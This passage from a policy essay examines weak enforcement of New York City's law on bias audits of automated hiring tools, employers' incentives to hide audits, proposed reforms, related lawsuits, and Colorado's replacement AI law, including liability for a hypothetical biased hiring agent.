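DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve tracking, use the technology office regularly, check that audits are renewed each year, and use interviews and demonstrations when it investigates a tool.

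The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might review some of them. The changes it rejected matter more than those it accepted because they would have brought in more cases. The accepted changes mostly improve how the department handles the cases it gets. If the department does not look for non-compliance, it will not find evidence that the problem is widespread.

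### The new commissioner

DCWP has since become much more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In February 2026 the department carried out inspections and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, as it announced in *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). It has also secured more than $2.3 million from four companies over work schedules and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*.

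None of that money came from Local Law 144. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a fine under that law. The department may have warned employers privately. Timko and Schmidt describe its past enforcement actions as rare, which implies that there were some, and they add that it did not check afterwards whether companies had fixed anything.

This could change soon. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, extra staff and new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale sells that kind of advice, so it has an interest in making enforcement seem likely, but the extra staff would address the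 department's main excuse.

The city seems less likely to widen the definition of which tools need an audit. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on hidden fees, pedicabs and self-storage, but none on hiring tools. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, but a study imposes no duty on employers.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

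Auditors said that some clients paid for an audit and never posted it. Some of these clients had decided that the law did not cover them, and others may have disliked the result. Outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart, because in either case they find no posted audit and see only another case of null compliance. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

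Publishing a bad result is risky because the law doesn't protect the employer from being sued over it. The employer has to post online figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer might otherwise spend months trying to get. A good result brings little benefit, because the law sets no pass mark that an employer can claim to have met. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the review confidential. That is sensible advice for a client, but it means the public may never see the most candid assessment of a tool.

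The maximum fine, $1,500 a day or $547,500 a year, is small compared with what an employer could pay to settle discrimination claims. The NYC Commission on Human Rights' *2026 Settlement Highlights* (2026) reports that an employer paid $31,000 to settle one applicant's claim under the city's Fair Chance Act, which restricts the use of criminal records in hiring. Eighteen settlements of that size would cost more than a year of maximum fines, and a biased hiring agent could reject hundreds of people.

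The odds of a fine matter as much as its size. Suppose the supermarket chain has a bad audit result and expects a discrimination case to cost it $5 million. If the chance of a maximum fine is 1% a year, the expected fine is $5,475, so hiding the audit is cheaper if publishing it would raise the chance of a lawsuit by more than 0.11 percentage points. Even if the chain were certain to get the maximum fine, hiding the audit would be cheaper if publishing it would raise that chance by more than about 11 points.

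The chain could face larger penalties if it also fails to tell candidates about the agent, because each missing notice is a separate violation under the statute. With 2,000 applicants from the city, the total could in theory rise by about $3 million. An employer that hides its audit also has a reason to skip the notices, since they would prompt people to look for the audit. A regulator that wanted a credible threat could therefore start by enforcing the notice requirement.

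### Filing, random checks, pass marks and safe harbours

The city could begin by requiring employers to file their audits with DCWP, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. Employers could then no longer erase last year's results by posting new ones at the same web address. An employer that uses screening software but thinks it is exempt would file a signed statement that names the software and explains how much weight the employer gives its output.

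The form is useful even if the department has no time to read it right away. Someone at the company has to make a decision and sign it, and an investigator can later compare the form with the company's records. The requirement does create paperwork for thousands of employers, but the form can be short. Filing does little about employers that lie or ignore the duty.

Random checks would catch some of those. If DCWP inspected 100 randomly chosen employers that hire in the city and found that 30 had broken the law, it could estimate the rate among all such employers at between 22% and 40%, which it cannot do by searching websites. Tax authorities and restaurant inspectors routinely check people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, so the city would have a precedent to cite when employers objected.

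A better objection is that the inspections would be expensive, because an inspector needs much longer to understand a hiring process than to check for a missing poster. Random checks would also be a weak deterrent. If 4,000 employers were eligible, each would face a 2.5% chance of inspection in a year, and an expected fine of under $14,000 even at the maximum penalty. That is too little to outweigh the fear of a $5 million lawsuit. Unless the city also raised the penalties, the checks would be worth doing mainly for what it would learn.

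A pass mark would give the results a consequence. Evidence from Gujarat's factories suggests that honest audits work better when a regulator can act on a bad reading. But a fixed minimum impact ratio is a crude test. If a tool gives every applicant a 20% chance of selection, and 100 men and 100 women apply, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 40% of the time by luck. Employers could also pool jobs until the ratio looked acceptable. And a binding ratio would probably draw a federal challenge, since the Justice Department already objects to the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

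Using the mark as a trigger would be safer. An employer whose ratio is both low and statistically significant would have to explain it, look for a less discriminatory configuration and test again. The employer could no longer just publish the ratio and do nothing, but it could keep the tool if it had a good justification.

A safe harbour, which gives legal protection to companies that test their tools, directly addresses the fear of lawsuits. Connecticut has a mild version that gives employers some credit for testing but no immunity. From October 2027, courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, as Washington Legal Foundation explains.

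The argument against stronger protection is that an employer could choose a lenient auditor and use the report to defend itself against people its software had harmed. Even Connecticut's version lets an employer show the court its favorable tests and withhold the others, unless the other side obtains them. New York City could not offer much protection anyway, because a city cannot stop people from suing under state or federal law.

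A narrow state law might work if it reduced penalties for an employer that publishes a bad result, fixes the problem within 90 days and publishes the retest, while still letting rejected applicants recover what they lost. Employers should get the reduction only if they disclose every test of the tool, including the failures. Filing and random checks should still come first, because rewarding publication will have little effect as long as employers can hide an audit with almost no consequences.

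### Lawsuits and the federal retreat

Rejected applicants have begun to sue the companies that sell hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him and others like him. A New York State Senate committee chair cited the case when opening a hearing in January 2026, as an example of harm from AI in high-risk settings (New York State Senate, 2026).

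Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may be the employers' legal agent, meaning that it acts on their behalf, because they had handed over part of the screening to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. New York's audits don't cover age discrimination, because they measure outcomes only by sex and race, so a tool with perfect published ratios could still reject older applicants unfairly.

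The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, argue that Eightfold's assessments of job applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like those of a credit bureau. If a court agrees, applicants would gain the right to learn about the reports and dispute errors in them without first proving discrimination. The argument might fit a hiring agent well, especially one that searches the web for information about candidates and writes up what it finds.

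The federal government is unlikely to bring cases about unequal outcomes. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and the 2026 moves against the federal selection guidelines go further. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal it. Applicants can still sue, though they have to find a lawyer and gather evidence without the government's help.

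Federal lawyers still act when an employer's AI openly excludes people. The Justice Department reached a $9,460 settlement with an IT firm over AI-written job advertisements that shut out American workers, according to New Kerala's *US Fines IT Firm $9,460 for AI-Generated Job Ads*. Berkshire Associates' *Department of Justice Obtains Settlement Based on AI-Generated Job Advertisements* concludes that the government will treat a violation by an AI tool like one by an employee. An advertisement is easy evidence because anyone can read it, but a hiring agent that asks women fewer questions leaves no comparable evidence in public.

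Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules on unequal outcomes:

- In New York, once a worker shows that a neutral policy has a disproportionate effect, the employer must show that the policy is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists, according to Schwartz Perry & Heller's *Key New York Employment Law Changes*.
- Illinois forbids the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and bars zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, as Washington Legal Foundation reports.
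- New Jersey's attorney general says that existing discrimination law applies in full to decisions that AI influences, according to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Guidance For Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination in New Jersey* (2026).

An employer that recruits nationally therefore still has good reason to measure its outcomes by group, but much less reason to disclose the results.

### What Colorado kept and dropped

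Colorado's original AI Act would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. It required risk management and impact assessments, which businesses criticised as too broad (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The legislature then replaced the Act before it applied to anyone.

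The new law drops the assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its remaining requirements mostly concern information and recourse. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to tell people that they use automated technology in a consequential decision, although a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of turning someone down, a deployer must describe the decision and the part the technology played. The person can then ask for the system's name and version number and the kinds of data it used, correct wrong data, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

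The statute requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". A recruiter who reads only the hiring agent's summary would not meet these requirements.

Some provisions suit agents better than anything in New York's law. Developers must notify their customers of updates likely to affect the system's results, including changes to model parameters and default settings. They must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. Deployers must keep records for three years to show compliance, but the law does not explicitly require these to include a log of each step an agent took.

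Some agents could also fall outside the law, which exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. The exemption is narrower than New York's loophole for prose, because a written summary of a candidate is still covered if it contains a recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. But companies and their lawyers will argue about what counts as an inference.

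Enforcement may be the weakest part of the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a company can correct a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests that this budget will pay for little searching for violations.

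Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, now calls his first attempt "pretty aggressive", in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A better argument for the change than businesses' complaints is that companies would have assessed themselves under the first law. The Dutch and Canadian experience suggests that organisations have reasons to rate their own systems as low-risk, whereas a notice at least reaches the person who lost the job.

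A notice to one person cannot reveal a pattern. A woman whom the supermarket's agent ranked 640th would learn that software had assessed her, but not whether it ranks women lower in general. The new law does not require the chain to calculate this. Colorado could have kept a simpler duty to measure outcomes by group while dropping the rest of the assessment. It now relies on discrimination suits to uncover the disparities an audit would have looked for.

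### If the supermarket's agent discriminates

The supermarket chain would be the first to answer for a biased hiring agent, because it is the employer and it rejected the applicants. Under Colorado's law, neither using automated technology nor complying with the law's notice and record-keeping duties is a defence to a discrimination claim. Connecticut has a similar rule on the use of automated technology.

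The vendor might be liable too. Colorado's statute allows claims under state discrimination law against both the deployer and the developer, and divides fault between them according to what each did. The developer is liable only if the customer used the product as the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed. A contract cannot make the chain pay for the vendor's own discriminatory acts, or make the vendor pay for the chain's, although both can buy insurance. Elsewhere in the United States, the vendor's liability is less clear and may depend on whether courts accept the agency theory in the Workday case.

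The duty will usually be harder to enforce against the model provider. In Colorado, a company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for use in such a system, or contracted for that use. The provider of a general language model probably does not count as a developer unless it promoted the model for hiring or agreed to that use.

Each party's share of the fault depends on which part of the configuration caused the bias. These are likely outcomes under Colorado's law, which no court has yet applied.

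| Cause of the bias | Who probably bears most of the fault | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain told the agent to mark down career breaks | The chain | Saved job requirements, with dates |
| The vendor told the agent to question only candidates who "look promising" | The vendor, and the chain if it saw the effect and did nothing | The vendor's instructions and the log of questions |
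| A model update made the agent react differently to women's names | The vendor, if it released the update without testing | Version records, update notices and tests of both versions |
| The chain used the agent for promotions, against the contract | The chain | The contract and the agent's settings |

A regulator needs far less evidence to enforce an audit mandate than to prove discrimination. To enforce Local Law 144, DCWP would have to show that the chain used the agent on a given date, that the agent's ranking carried enough weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply, and that the chain lacked a recent audit, a public summary or the required notices. The 1,800 rejection emails would prove the second point if the agent sent them before any recruiter had opened an application.

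A discrimination case under New York State's test starts with the outcomes. In the earlier example, 130 of 1,000 men and 70 of 1,000 women reached the recruiter, an impact ratio of 0.54. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.5). The chain would then have to show that the ranking serves the job and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

An investigator could use the agent's logs and a test copy to settle that second point. They could change one instruction, so that the agent questions everyone whose application is unclear, and run the same applications again with recorded answers or a simulated applicant. If 104 men and 96 women now reach the top 200, and experienced recruiters find the new group just as qualified without knowing which version chose it, the chain will struggle to argue that it had no alternative.

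All of this depends on records that the vendor may delete after a few months. The regulator's first letter should therefore tell the chain and the vendor to preserve the logs, instructions and model version, before asking either for an explanation.
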